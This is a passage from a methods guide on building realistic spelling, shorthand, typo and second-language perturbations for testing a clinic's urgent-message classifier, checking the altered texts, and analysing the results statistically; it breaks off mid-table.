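The quickest realistic method is to reverse a list of abbreviations, so that looking up "people" returns "ppl". HELM does the same with a list of misspellings. Dekker and van der Goot's generator combines several abbreviation lists with rules for dropping vowels, removing apostrophes and changing endings. It also adds typos and misspellings.

They tested the generator by using its output to train a program that restores standard spelling. Leaving every word unchanged gave 89.4 percent accuracy on a set of real tweets. Training on tweets that people had corrected raised this to 95.9 percent. Training on the generated text raised it to 94.1 percent, about 70 percent of the gain from the corrected tweets. Replacements taken from words that occur in similar contexts, which need no lists, gave about half of that gain.

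Lists go out of date, however. The ones behind this generator date from 2011 to 2017, so they lack newer forms and keep some that people have dropped. Like lists of misspellings, they also leave out how common each form is. A list may also come from the wrong community. For example, a list of medical abbreviations would turn "short of breath" into "SOB", which clinicians write in their notes but few patients would use.

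### Counting short forms in corrected posts

Normalised posts, which pair nonstandard words with their standard forms, can be used to count how often writers use each shortened form. The largest public source is MultiLexNorm, which appeared in 2021 and puts 12 collections of social media posts into one format. Buaphet and colleagues' later version adds Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese.

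To use such a collection in reverse, a program counts how often people wrote a word w as the form s:

P(s | w) = (number of times w appears as s) / (number of times w appears in any form)

Suppose "because" occurs 200 times in the standard versions, and the writers typed "bc" 30 times and "cuz" 20 times. The program then changes "because" to "bc" with 15 percent probability and to "cuz" with 10 percent probability, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

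Samuel and Straka (2021), in *ÚFAL at MultiLexNorm 2021*, used this method to make extra training data for a normalisation system. From the English posts, they estimated a 39.7 percent chance that "people" becomes "ppl" and a 46.8 percent chance that a word loses its apostrophe. They also found habits that no English rule would produce. For example, Indonesian forms some plurals by repeating the noun, but writers often write the noun once and put a "2" after it.

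These collections are small. The English one has about 74,000 words, of which about 5,100 are non-standard, so a word like "breathe" may rarely appear. The Spanish training set has only about 550 non-standard words. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a small normalisation model on this set, and the model introduced more errors than it corrected. For words missing from the counts, the tester can use the vowel-dropping pattern that Gorman and colleagues found. The English annotators did not correct capitalisation, so the clinic has to count missing capitals in its own messages.

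Ambiguous short forms can also add false pairs to the counts. An annotator who sees "ur" has to decide whether the writer meant "your" or "you're", and may guess wrong. Gorman and colleagues cite an earlier project in which annotators often disagreed about such cases. But agreement can be much better: the three people who annotated the Korean posts for Buaphet and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.92.

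Most English forms in these posts seem to have one dominant meaning. Buaphet and colleagues tried a program that replaces each word with its most frequent standard form, ignoring the rest of the sentence. The number of words it fixed, minus the number of new errors it introduced, was 65 percent of the non-standard words in English but only 6 percent in Japanese.

Replacing a word with a correct abbreviation can still give the altered text a second meaning. In the cancer forum that Park and colleagues studied, "BC" could mean breast cancer, so "I'm worried bc of my scan" is harder to read there than elsewhere. The clinic shouldn't automatically delete such forms, since its patients may use them, but it should check that a nurse can still tell what the message means.

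### Grouping spellings that sound alike

A tester can also collect variants directly from posts, without annotators. Le, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *CRYPTEXT*, describe a database, CrypText, of over 2 million word forms from online posts. It finds variants in these steps:

1. It gives every form a code made up of its first two letters and digits for the remaining consonants. Consonants with similar sounds share a digit, and vowels get none, so "dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630.
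2. It puts all forms with the same code into one group.
3. When a user looks up a word, it returns the forms in that word's group that are at most three single-letter changes away.

CrypText alters a text by replacing a chosen share of its words, each with a random variant from that word's group. CrypText can find new spellings as soon as people start using them, so its data needn't go out of date.

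But different words can share a code. "Breathe" and "bread" both become BR300, because "t" and "d" have the same digit. The two words are also three changes apart, so the program could produce "I cannot bread properly". It would also miss "cnt" for "cannot", since the first two letters differ. Keeping only the first letter in the code would add "cnt" to the group, but it would also add "count".

CrypText uses a language model to rank candidates by how well they fit the sentence when it restores standard spelling, but not when it alters a text. A tester could add this ranking to the altering step, or have someone read the list of variants and delete the false ones.

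The database also draws mostly on collections made for detecting abuse, and many of its spellings disguise or mock a word rather than save typing. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, lost nearly 10 percent of its accuracy when Le and colleagues set the share of altered text to 25 percent, but the alterations included both disguised words and ordinary informal ones. The clinic can leave out disguised spellings.

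### One writer's short forms go together

Suppose the clinic has counted short forms in its own messages and put these probabilities into its dictionary:

| Standard word | Short form | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| and | n | 0.30 |
| cannot | cnt | 0.20 |
| properly | prply | 0.10 |

For each word in "My chest hurts and I cannot breathe properly", the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shortens the word if the number is below that word's probability of being shortened. If it draws 0.12 for "and", 0.64 for "cannot" and 0.85 for "properly", the result is "My chest hurts n I cannot breathe properly".

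If each word is shortened independently, 50.4 percent of messages keep all three words in full (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), and only 0.6 percent shorten all three (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1). Real patients are unlikely to write this way, because a probability of 0.30 for "n" probably means that some people write it most of the time and others never do.

Now suppose that 40 percent of patients shorten words and the rest never do. Those who do so write "n" with a probability of 0.75, "cnt" with 0.50 and "prply" with 0.25. The averages across all patients are the same as before, but the messages are not:

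| | Separate draws | Two kinds of writer |
|---|---|---|
| Short forms per message, on average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Messages with none of the three | 50.4% | 63.8% |
| Messages with all three | 0.6% | 3.8% |

Heavily shortened messages are now six times as common. Separate draws would leave out nearly all of them, which makes the test too easy, just as a uniform error rate does.

Existing generators mostly ignore which habits occur together. Gorman and colleagues treat each word as independent and call this a simplifying assumption. Dekker and van der Goot give each tweet only one category of change, so a generated tweet can have missing apostrophes or clipped words but never both. The clinic can group its sample by patient and note which habits occur together. The program can then randomly pick a type for each simulated writer, which sets the probabilities of short forms, missing capitals and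 missing apostrophes in all of that writer's messages. As with misspellings, it should also choose between competing forms, such as "cnt" and "cant", once per writer.

### Inserting "lol" at random

Some tests add slang to a text instead of replacing words. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested models that had been compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. One of their 15 perturbations inserts expressions such as "lol", "rofl" and "imo" at random places, as in "What is the capital of France rofl?"

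They used two intensities, 4 and 16 changes per prompt, but capped the changes at the number of words in the prompt. The eight-word chest-pain message would get four insertions at the lower intensity, as in "My lol chest hurts imo and I cannot rofl breathe lol properly", and eight at the higher one.

Every original word is still there in its standard spelling, so a model can do well even if it can't interpret "cnt" as "cannot". The test measures how well a model ignores irrelevant words, which is useful, but it gives little evidence of how well the model handles writing by people who shorten their words. Ayadi and colleagues' main results also average all 15 perturbations, which hides the effect of slang.

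Insertion can also change the correct label. "My chest hurts lol" might be a joke or a frightened patient playing down the pain, and a nurse could reasonably be unsure which. If the clinic wants to include "lol", it should insert it where its patients do and have people relabel the altered messages.

### Vietnamese shorthand, typing noise and missing accents

*How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (Ha, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) compares how shorthand and other changes to text affect four classifiers. These models choose from a list of labels without writing any text. The 13 tests included detecting hate speech, sorting customer complaints and recognising what someone asking a medical question wants to know. None of the models had been trained on these particular tasks.

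Each text had three altered versions. In the first, each word with an entry in the dictionary had an 80 percent chance of being replaced with teencode, such as "ko" for *không* ("not"). The second added typing noise, including errors from Telex, a system for typing Vietnamese accents on an ordinary keyboard. The third removed all diacritics, the marks that show tones and distinguish vowels. Many Vietnamese words differ only in these marks, but people often leave them out online.

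The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed and false labels for each category and then averages the categories, out of 100. The table shows the average change in points:

| | Teencode | Typing noise | No diacritics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts altered | 62% | 90% | 98% |
| Characters altered | 2.1% | 4.9% | 18.3% |
| JEV | −1.1 | −3.1 | −9.5 |
| GLiNER | −1.0 | −3.9 | −14.8 |
| LAYA | −0.5 | −2.9 | −13.8 |
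| Quyet | −0.5 | −4.5 | −15.5 |

Teencode shorthand lowered scores only slightly on average, but it also altered the fewest characters. JEV, the best of the four models, lost about half a point for each percent of characters altered, regardless of the kind of change. For LAYA and Quyet, teencode lowered scores less than the other changes did, even per percent of characters altered. The effect also varied by task. Teencode lowered JEV's score by 5.1 points on recognising emotions in social media posts, where it altered more of the text than in any other test.

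Individual decisions changed far more often than the scores suggest. Ha and colleagues report these shares for the texts without diacritics:

| Model | Decisions changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to a different wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 19.6% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| GLiNER | 19.8% | 12.3% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Quyet | 40.6% | 23.3% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| LAYA | 54.3% | 28.0% | 12.2% | 14.2% |

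LAYA's score fell by less than Quyet's, although LAYA changed its decision on over half of the texts. GLiNER appears as stable as JEV, but this is because it gave nearly every text the same label on some tasks, so altering the text rarely changed the result. In the original hate speech test, it labelled 6,678 of 6,680 posts "hate".

In 194 pairs of sentences, Ha and colleagues changed only the word *không* ("not"), replacing it with a short form such as "ko" or "k". The models classified the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. LAYA's accuracy fell from 67.0 to 44.9 percent, and it predicted "contradiction" much less often, so it may have missed the negation. JEV's accuracy fell from 83.0 to 78.4 percent. The typing-noise program left *không* and several other negative words unchanged, so its results may understate the harm that real typos do.

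The clinic's separate test for misspellings of "cannot" and similar words should therefore also include the short forms that its patients write.

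## Checking that the altered texts are plausible and keep their labels

Any of these programs can produce a message that no patient would write, or one that a nurse would no longer call urgent. A low score on such messages says little about the classifier. Before running the test, the clinic should therefore make four separate checks on a random sample of the altered texts:

| Check | Question | How to answer it |
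|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could someone in the group have written this? | Members of the group rate generated and authentic messages |
| Frequency | Does the whole set have the right mix of errors? | Compare it with authentic messages |
| Meaning | Do both versions mean the same? | Compare each altered message with its original |
| Label | What label does the altered message deserve? | Nurses label it without seeing the original |

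### Whether someone in the group could have written it

The best judges are people who share the writers' first language, because they have seen and made the same errors. In *Native language identification by human judges* (2019), Finnish and Spanish speakers read 40 learners' essays in English and tried to pick out those by speakers of their own language. The best Finnish raters were right more than 80 percent of the time, and the best Spanish raters more than 90 percent. In *Oracle and Human Baselines for Native Language Identification* (Malmasi, Tetreault and Dras, 2015), ten multilingual professors and researchers chose each writer's first language from five options. They were right 37.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and some said they had seen little writing by speakers of certain languages.

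Part of that gap exists because choosing among five languages is harder than recognising one's own, and because half of the essays in the second study had also been difficult for computer systems. Still, a Spanish-speaking nurse is probably a better judge of "estomach" than a linguist who has never taught Spanish speakers.

The clinic could check plausibility in these steps:

1. Recruit at least five raters from the group, such as Spanish-speaking staff or patients.
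2. Give each of them 60 messages in random order: 20 authentic, 20 generated and 20 with random letter changes.
3. Ask "Could someone you know have written this?" without giving examples of typical errors.
4. Compare how many messages of each kind the raters accept.

Showing the raters examples would steer their judgments, as may have happened in the ratings that Zhao and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues collected. The authentic messages show how often the raters suspect unaltered text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found that people suspected a computer of altering 60 percent of the texts it had altered and 21 percent of those it hadn't. The random edits show whether the raters reject anything at all.

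This check is easy to pass because, as Sperduti and Moreo point out, a person could plausibly make any misspelling that a program generates. Errors can also look convincing without being common. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) mixed students' faulty programs with ones that Claude Sonnet 4 had written to imitate them. Two annotators mistook 84 percent of the model's programs for students' work and rated its errors as more plausible than the real ones (4.27 against 3.78 out of 5).

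Yet the model made a different mix of errors from the students. Faulty conditions, such as a wrong test in an "if" statement, made up 46 percent of its errors and 25 percent of theirs. Students more often made several mistakes at once or mistakes that fitted no category, and annotators found these less typical. A test set made up of typical-looking errors could therefore get high ratings and still misrepresent how the clinic's patients write.

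### Comparing the mix of errors

To check frequencies, the clinic needs authentic messages that it did not use to build the perturbation model. It can split its 200 corrected messages into two halves, keeping each patient's messages together, and build the model from one half. It then compares the errors in the altered texts with those in the other half. Suppose it finds this:

| Type of error | Authentic | Generated | Difference |
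|---|---|---|---|
| Missing apostrophe | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Misspelling | 25% | 20% | −5 |
| Typing slip | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| Article or preposition | 15% | 10% | −5 |
| Other grammar | 10% | 15% | +5 |

The total variation distance sums up the differences in one number:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of type i among the authentic errors and qᵢ is its share among the generated ones. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no type in common. In the example, it is (10 + 5 + 15 + 5 + 5) / 2 = 20 percentage points, or 0.20. The program would have to change the type of a fifth of its errors to match the patients' shares. The same calculation for the Java errors gives about 0.34.

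Even two samples of real writing differ somewhat, so the clinic should first measure the distance between the two halves of its authentic sample. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured a similar baseline in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, which compared real users with 24 language models that play the user in conversations with a chatbot. On a related measure, where 0 also means identical, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 in conversations about coding, while the best simulator differed from real users by 0.246. If each half of the clinic's sample contains 320 errors, chance alone would make the halves differ by about 0.06 on average, and by more if patients tend to repeat their own errors. A distance of 0.20 is therefore too large to ignore.

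Mehri and colleagues also distinguish between simulating things people rarely do and leaving out things they often do. In the example, the program makes too many typing slips and drops too few apostrophes. The extra slips could make the classifier look worse than it is, while keeping too many apostrophes could hide a weakness.

The clinic should check the error rate as well as the mix of errors, because altered texts can match real ones in the mix but not the rate. Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, trained language models on learners' essays with the errors marked, then had them write new essays. The mix of errors was broadly similar to the learners', but the new essays generally had fewer errors per 100 words. The mix differed most in one of the three collections, where missing punctuation made up 31 percent of the generated errors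 and 14 percent of the real ones. Software had marked the errors in that collection, which may have contributed to the difference. The clinic should have the same people mark the errors in both of its sets.

### Training a classifier to spot generated errors

Two sets can have the same mix of error types and still differ in detail, for instance in which words contain the errors. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a general way to find such differences: train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If they don't differ, it can't do better than guessing. The clinic would take these steps:

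1. Take corrected messages that did not go into building the perturbation model and split them at random into two equal groups.
2. Keep the first group as the patients wrote it. For the second group, run the perturbation model on the corrected versions.
3. Label the messages "real" or "generated", shuffle them and set half aside.
4. Train a simple classifier on the other half, such as one that counts words and short sequences of letters.
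5. Measure its accuracy on the messages set aside and compare it with 50 percent.

Both groups must come from the same pool of messages. Otherwise the classifier might learn that one group mentions eye drops more often, which has nothing to do with errors.

The number of messages limits what this check can find. With n messages set aside, the accuracy from pure guessing has a standard deviation of √(1/(4n)), which is 5 percentage points for 100 messages, so an accuracy of up to about 58 percent could be luck. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55 percent, then by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula a test on 100 messages would detect the difference from guessing only 26 percent of the time, and a test on 1,000 messages 94 percent of the time. With a few hundred messages, the clinic can find only large faults.

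High accuracy shows that the sets differ, but the difference may not matter. The classifier might reach 90 percent just because patients sometimes type two spaces and the program never does. The clinic should look at which features the classifier relies on most. If the classifier treats a lower-case "i" as a sign that a message is real, the clinic can add missing capitals to the perturbation model and repeat the check.

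Accuracy near 50 percent could mean that the errors are realistic or that the classifier is too weak to detect the difference. To find out which, the clinic can run the same check on random letter changes, which should be easy to detect.

Human review is a poor substitute for this check. *Wronging a Right* (Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2018) reports that a human annotator looking for sentences with generated learner errors achieved an F1 score of 39 out of 100 at best. F1 falls when the annotator misses generated sentences or wrongly flags real ones.

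### Whether the meaning survives

To check meaning, raters compare the altered message with the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking them whether the changes preserve the meaning, rather than how similar the texts are, because texts like "I can breathe" and "I cannot breathe" look very similar but have opposite meanings. Raters answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and a text passes if its average is at least 4 ("agree").

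Comparing thousands of pairs by hand takes a long time, so some testers use a language model as the judge. Tran evaluated the IBM toolkit perturber this way. Its perturbations form 11 families, and Llama 3.3 70B judged 313 pairs of original and altered texts. These are the shares that it judged to have the same meaning:

| Perturbations | Same meaning |
|---|---|
| Layout, equivalent forms such as other date formats, and padding at the ends | 1.00 |
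| Word-level changes, such as typos, synonyms and dropped words | 0.74 |
| Average for all perturbations meant to keep the meaning | 0.67 |
| Perturbations known to change the content (negative control) | 0.15 |

A judge could score well by approving texts that had hardly changed, so Tran also measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes between the original and altered texts, adjusted for their length. The median was 0.52 for a language model's rewrites, so the judge was approving texts that looked quite different. However, the correlation between the judge's approval and edit distance was −0.37, so the judge tended to reject texts that had changed more.

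The negative control consists mostly of perturbations that add hidden instructions. The judge rejected most of these, so it can recognise large changes in meaning, but it may still be unreliable on a single typo. It also rejected about a quarter of the word-level changes, and the results don't show whether those texts had lost their meaning or the judge was too strict. All 313 pairs come from six original texts, so the rates could be very different for patients' messages. At least one verdict looks wrong, because the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

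A judge model that sees both versions can also tell that "cheat" stands for "chest", but the nurse sees only "cheat". If the judge and the clinic's classifier are similar models, they may misread the same texts. The clinic can use a model to sort the pairs, but people should read every pair it rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. When people reviewed the texts that Trans-EnV's automatic checker had accepted, they disagreed with the checker on about one in six.

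A changed answer shows a fault in the model only if the altered text kept its meaning. When perturber swapped commonly confused words, about fifty answers changed. Accuracy on the 1,172 questions fell by an average of 0.85 percentage points, or about ten questions. If all fifty answers changed between right and wrong, about 30 became wrong and 20 became right.

In one case, the question became "Which off the following is most likely a learned behavior?" and the model's answer changed from using a fork to jumping at a loud noise. The extra "f" would not mislead a human reader, so the changed answer is a model failure rather than a flaw in the test.

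### Labelling the altered texts to find the human ceiling

An altered message can keep its label even when its meaning changes, depending on how the label is defined. Suppose a patient mistypes "cannot" and autocorrect changes it to "can", so the message reads "My chest hurts and I can breathe properly". If the clinic treats all chest pain as urgent, the label stays the same. If it reserves "urgent" for chest pain with breathing trouble, the correct label is now "not urgent", and a test that copies the original label would mark a correct decision as wrong.

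To catch such cases, people have to label the altered texts without seeing the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose study is a good model, asked 378 people to judge whether short reviews were positive or negative. Nine programs had replaced words in some of the reviews to fool a classifier. Each person saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, and never two versions of the same review. Participants compared altered reviews with the originals only later.

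The participants labelled 88.8 percent of the unaltered reviews correctly and 71.9 percent of the altered ones. For two of the programs, the figure was 55.4 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Altering a text can change its correct label. In *TCAB* (2022), a collection of similar altered texts, one program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which turned a negative review into a positive one. Realistic errors should change far fewer labels, because nobody selects them for their effect on a classifier, but the clinic still needs to measure how many they change.

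The clinic can ask the nurses who normally sort messages to label a mix of clean and altered ones, with no nurse seeing both versions of a message. Suppose their labels match the original ones on 96 percent of the clean messages and 90 percent of the altered ones. The 90 percent is the human ceiling, the most the clinic can reasonably expect of a classifier on the altered set. If the classifier's accuracy falls from 94 to 87 percent, most of the drop may come from messages that are hard for anyone to understand. If it falls to 75 percent, the classifier is mislabeling some altered messages that the nurses label correctly.

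A classifier can exceed this ceiling because nurses make careless mistakes and the classifier may guess better when a message is unclear. Three nurses voting on each message would usually set a higher ceiling than one nurse. The choice of nurses may also matter. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people's proficiency in English didn't affect their labels, but the texts in that study did not imitate L2 writing. A Spanish-speaking nurse may understand "it hurts me the chest" more easily than a colleague who doesn't speak Spanish, so the ceiling should be measured with the people who will read the messages in practice.

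### What happens when testers drop the hard messages

Deleting every altered message that the nurses mislabelled can inflate the classifier's measured accuracy. Suppose the nurses label 900 out of 1,000 messages correctly, and the classifier gets 855 of those 900 right and 40 of the other 100. Its accuracy is 89.5 percent on the full set but 95 percent on the 900.

The clinic should report both figures. The higher one measures how well the classifier does on messages that nurses can understand. It leaves out patients whose errors made their messages unclear to everyone, and some of them may be in danger. The patient who typed "can" instead of "can't" still can't breathe properly. A better classifier may not help that patient, but asking them to confirm their symptoms could.

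Dropping messages also distorts comparisons between error rates. If the clinic drops 2 percent of the messages with few errors and 15 percent of those with many, the second set loses more of its hardest messages, and the gap between the classifier's scores on the two sets shrinks. If the clinic drops one version of a message, it should therefore drop every version, including the clean one.

The clinic should check the altered messages before it sees the classifier's results. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words in texts to make a classifier change its decision. Other people judged that only 58 percent of the successful attempts had kept their original sentiment. Many of a classifier's apparent errors may therefore be faults in the test. But if the clinic reviews only the errors, deleting the faulty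 ones can only raise the score, because faulty messages that the classifier happened to get "right" stay in the set.

The clinic should also decide in advance what justifies dropping a message. It can remove "I cannot bread properly", which no patient would write, and correct the program that produced it. It should keep any message a patient could plausibly have written, even if the nurses find it hard to label.

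## Running the test and computing the results

Once the messages are checked, the clinic can run the classifier on matched pairs, each a clean message and an altered version of it. The two texts differ only in their errors, so any difference between the classifier's decisions comes from those errors or from randomness in the classifier.

### The procedure

1. Write down all the settings before seeing any scores. These include the classifier's version and threshold, the error rates, the main measure and the smallest drop that would matter.
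2. Generate several altered versions of each clean message, say five, with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random draws, so the same seed always produces the same version.
3. Alter only the patient's words. Leave the instructions to the model, the names of the labels and any worked examples unchanged.
4. Test each source of variation separately, such as slips alone and L2 grammar alone, and then test them in combination.
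5. Run the classifier on every altered version once and on every clean message twice, with the settings it will have in daily use.

Step 1 matters because four programs at five error rates give 20 results, and a clinic that has already decided to buy the classifier could pick the most favorable one. In step 2, one version of the chest-pain message might have its only typo in "and", while another might have it in "breathe". Step 3 limits the test to what patients write, because the clinic writes its instructions once and can proofread them.

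The second run on clean messages measures how often the classifier gives the same message a different label. Language models' output is often partly random, and *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, notes that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls comparing a model with itself a null test. Kaplan cites measurements from 2024 in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8 and 7.0 percent of repeated questions. If the clinic's classifier is also inconsistent, errors in the messages might explain only part of its flip rate, or none of it.

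*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the model's temperature to remove this noise, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature. Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and changing it can shift the average score as well as the noise.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy on clean messages minus accuracy on altered ones |
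| Flip rate | Share of matched pairs on which the decision changes |
| Worst-case accuracy | Share of source messages that the classifier labels correctly in every altered version |
| Missed alarms | Share of urgent messages marked "not urgent" |
| False alarms | Share of non-urgent messages marked "urgent" |

Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 messages, with one altered version of each, and the classifier gets 900 of the clean ones right. On the altered versions, 40 correct decisions turn wrong and 25 wrong ones turn right:

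- accuracy drop: (40 − 25) / 1,000 = 1.5 percentage points
- flip rate: (40 + 25) / 1,000 = 6.5 percent

When there are only two labels, every flip changes whether the decision is correct, but with more labels a decision can also flip from one wrong label to another, as happened with the Vietnamese classifiers. The accuracy drop does not count those flips.

A drop of 1.5 points sounds harmless. Now suppose that 100 of the messages are urgent and that the flips fall like this:

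| | Urgent (100) | Not urgent (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the clean version | 10 | 90 |
| Right to wrong | 22 | 18 |
| Wrong to right | 2 | 23 |
| Wrong on the altered version | 30 | 85 |

Missed alarms have tripled, from 10 to 30 percent, while false alarms have fallen slightly, from 10 to 9.4 percent. This could happen if errors in the text tend to lower the score that the classifier compares with its threshold. The rise in missed alarms matters most, but it barely affects overall accuracy because urgent messages are rare.

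Missed urgent messages and false alarms both depend on the threshold, so the clinic should use the same one for clean and altered messages. In daily use, messages won't be labelled by whether the patient makes many errors. If the clinic lowered the threshold after seeing these results, it could catch more urgent messages but would also get more false alarms. That may be a sensible fix, but the clinic would need new messages to test how well it works.

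Worst-case accuracy is the share of messages that the classifier gets right in every altered version, so measuring it requires several versions of each message. With five versions per message, a classifier might be right on 88 percent of all altered versions but have a worst-case accuracy of only 80 percent. Adding versions can lower this figure but never raise it, so it means little unless the clinic also reports how many versions it used. The measure is also less severe than worst-case accuracy in an adversarial test, which searches for the versions that cause the most errors.

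### Whether the drop could be chance

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired decisions, uses only the pairs in which the classifier went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the errors did no net harm, each of these changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b changes from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 25)² / 65 = 3.46

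The test statistic would have to reach 3.84 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the clinic's result falls just short. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and gives 3.02 for the clinic.

With fewer than about 25 changes, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, in which one method was right on eight that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened once. The probability of a split at least this uneven is 20/512, or 3.9 percent, so even nine changes can be enough.

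The same drop is stronger evidence when it comes from fewer changed decisions. If 18 decisions had turned wrong and 3 had turned right, the drop would still be 1.5 points, but the statistic would be 10.7. A small net change can therefore be significant. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), a perturbation changed one model's accuracy at judging breast density by only 1.8 points, but the change was significant.

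A result that isn't significant at the 5 percent level doesn't show that the errors are harmless. The 95 percent confidence interval for the clinic's drop runs from −0.1 to 3.1 points, so if the clinic decided beforehand that a 2-point drop would matter, the test doesn't show whether the drop is that large. If the true drop is 1.5 points and the flip rate is 6.5 percent, the clinic would need about 2,300 messages for an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

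For urgent messages alone, a split of 22 to 2 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. That evidence would be convincing even if the clinic had decided to look at urgent messages only after the test. A weaker result would not be, so the clinic should choose missed alarms as its main measure at the start.

The clinic gets this much precision only because it compares two versions of the same messages. If it used clean messages from one group of 1,000 patients and altered messages from another, the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) works through a similar case for two models on 164 programming problems. Without pairing, the models' scores would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

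Each additional comparison raises the chance of a fluke. If the clinic tests ten altered sets that do no harm, and the results are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 percent level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.5 percent. The same applies to a clinic choosing among several classifiers. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about which of two models is better are reliable only after accounting for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

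### Resampling messages, not versions

If the clinic has only 200 labelled messages and makes five altered versions of each, the resulting 1,000 texts contain less information than 1,000 different messages would. For example, if a message describes crushing chest pain in three different ways, the classifier will probably get all five versions right, so the fifth adds almost no information beyond the first.

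The loss depends on ρ, the correlation between the results on two versions of the same message. With K versions of each message and N texts in all, the number of independent texts that would give the same precision is:

N / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the clinic's 1,000 texts give only as much information as 1,000 / 3, or about 333, independent texts. An interval that treats all 1,000 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Miller found factors of this size in real tests. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one for a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and three times the naive one for a reading test with many questions on each passage.

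To get a correct interval for the accuracy drop, the clinic can resample its source messages (or its patients, if some wrote several) as it did when estimating the error rate. Each time it draws a message, it takes the clean text and all five versions together. Kaplan similarly resamples test questions rather than the six paraphrases of each question. The clinic also shouldn't put all 1,000 pairs into McNemar's test, which assumes they are independent.

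Each extra version of a message improves the estimate less than the last. Miller works out an example for repeated answers to the same question, which follows the same arithmetic. Using two answers instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, using four cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new messages can keep reducing the variance without such a limit. If the clinic could label 1,000 messages, one version of each would estimate the average drop more precisely than five versions of 200. But labeling takes nurses' time and versions take almost no effort to make, so most testers will use several versions of fewer messages.

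Resampling messages also gives an interval that applies to future messages, which are what the clinic is asking about. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish accuracy on the items in a test from accuracy on the wider range of similar items. Resampling only the versions would give a narrower interval, but it would apply only to these 200 messages, not to next month's. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the test used the wrong error rate or included misspellings that patients don't make.

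### L2 English and slips together

A Spanish-speaking patient typing on a phone makes both grammatical errors and typos, and their combined harm may not equal the sum of their separate harms. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* by running Trans-EnV on the text and then MulTypo. They used Trans-EnV to imitate beginners with eight first languages (Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish) and MulTypo to add typos at rates of 10, 40 and 70 percent. They ran each of four models on six tests under four conditions: clean text, L2 English, typos, and both.

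To measure how the two sources combine, they define an interaction term:

δ = (drop from L2 English + drop from slips) − drop from both

If δ is zero, the combined harm equals the sum of the separate harms. A positive δ means the combination does less harm than that sum, and a negative δ means it does more. For LLaMA-3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the drops at the highest slip rate were 0.206 for L2 English, 0.191 for slips and 0.269 for both. So δ is 0.206 + 0.191 − 0.269 = 0.128, or almost 13 percentage points less harm than the sum.

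Liu and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that after one kind of error has lowered the score, the other can lower it little further. Guessing may explain much of it. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would still score about 25 percent. LLaMA's clean score was 69.2, which is 44.2 points above chance. It kept 57 percent of that margin with slips and 53 percent with L2 English. If each removes the same share whether or not the other is present, the two together should leave about 30 percent, for a score of 38.4.

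The same calculation for all four models, using the average over the eight first languages and slips in 70 percent of words, gives these scores:

| Model | Clean | Both, predicted by adding the drops | Both, predicted by shrinking the margin above chance | Both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
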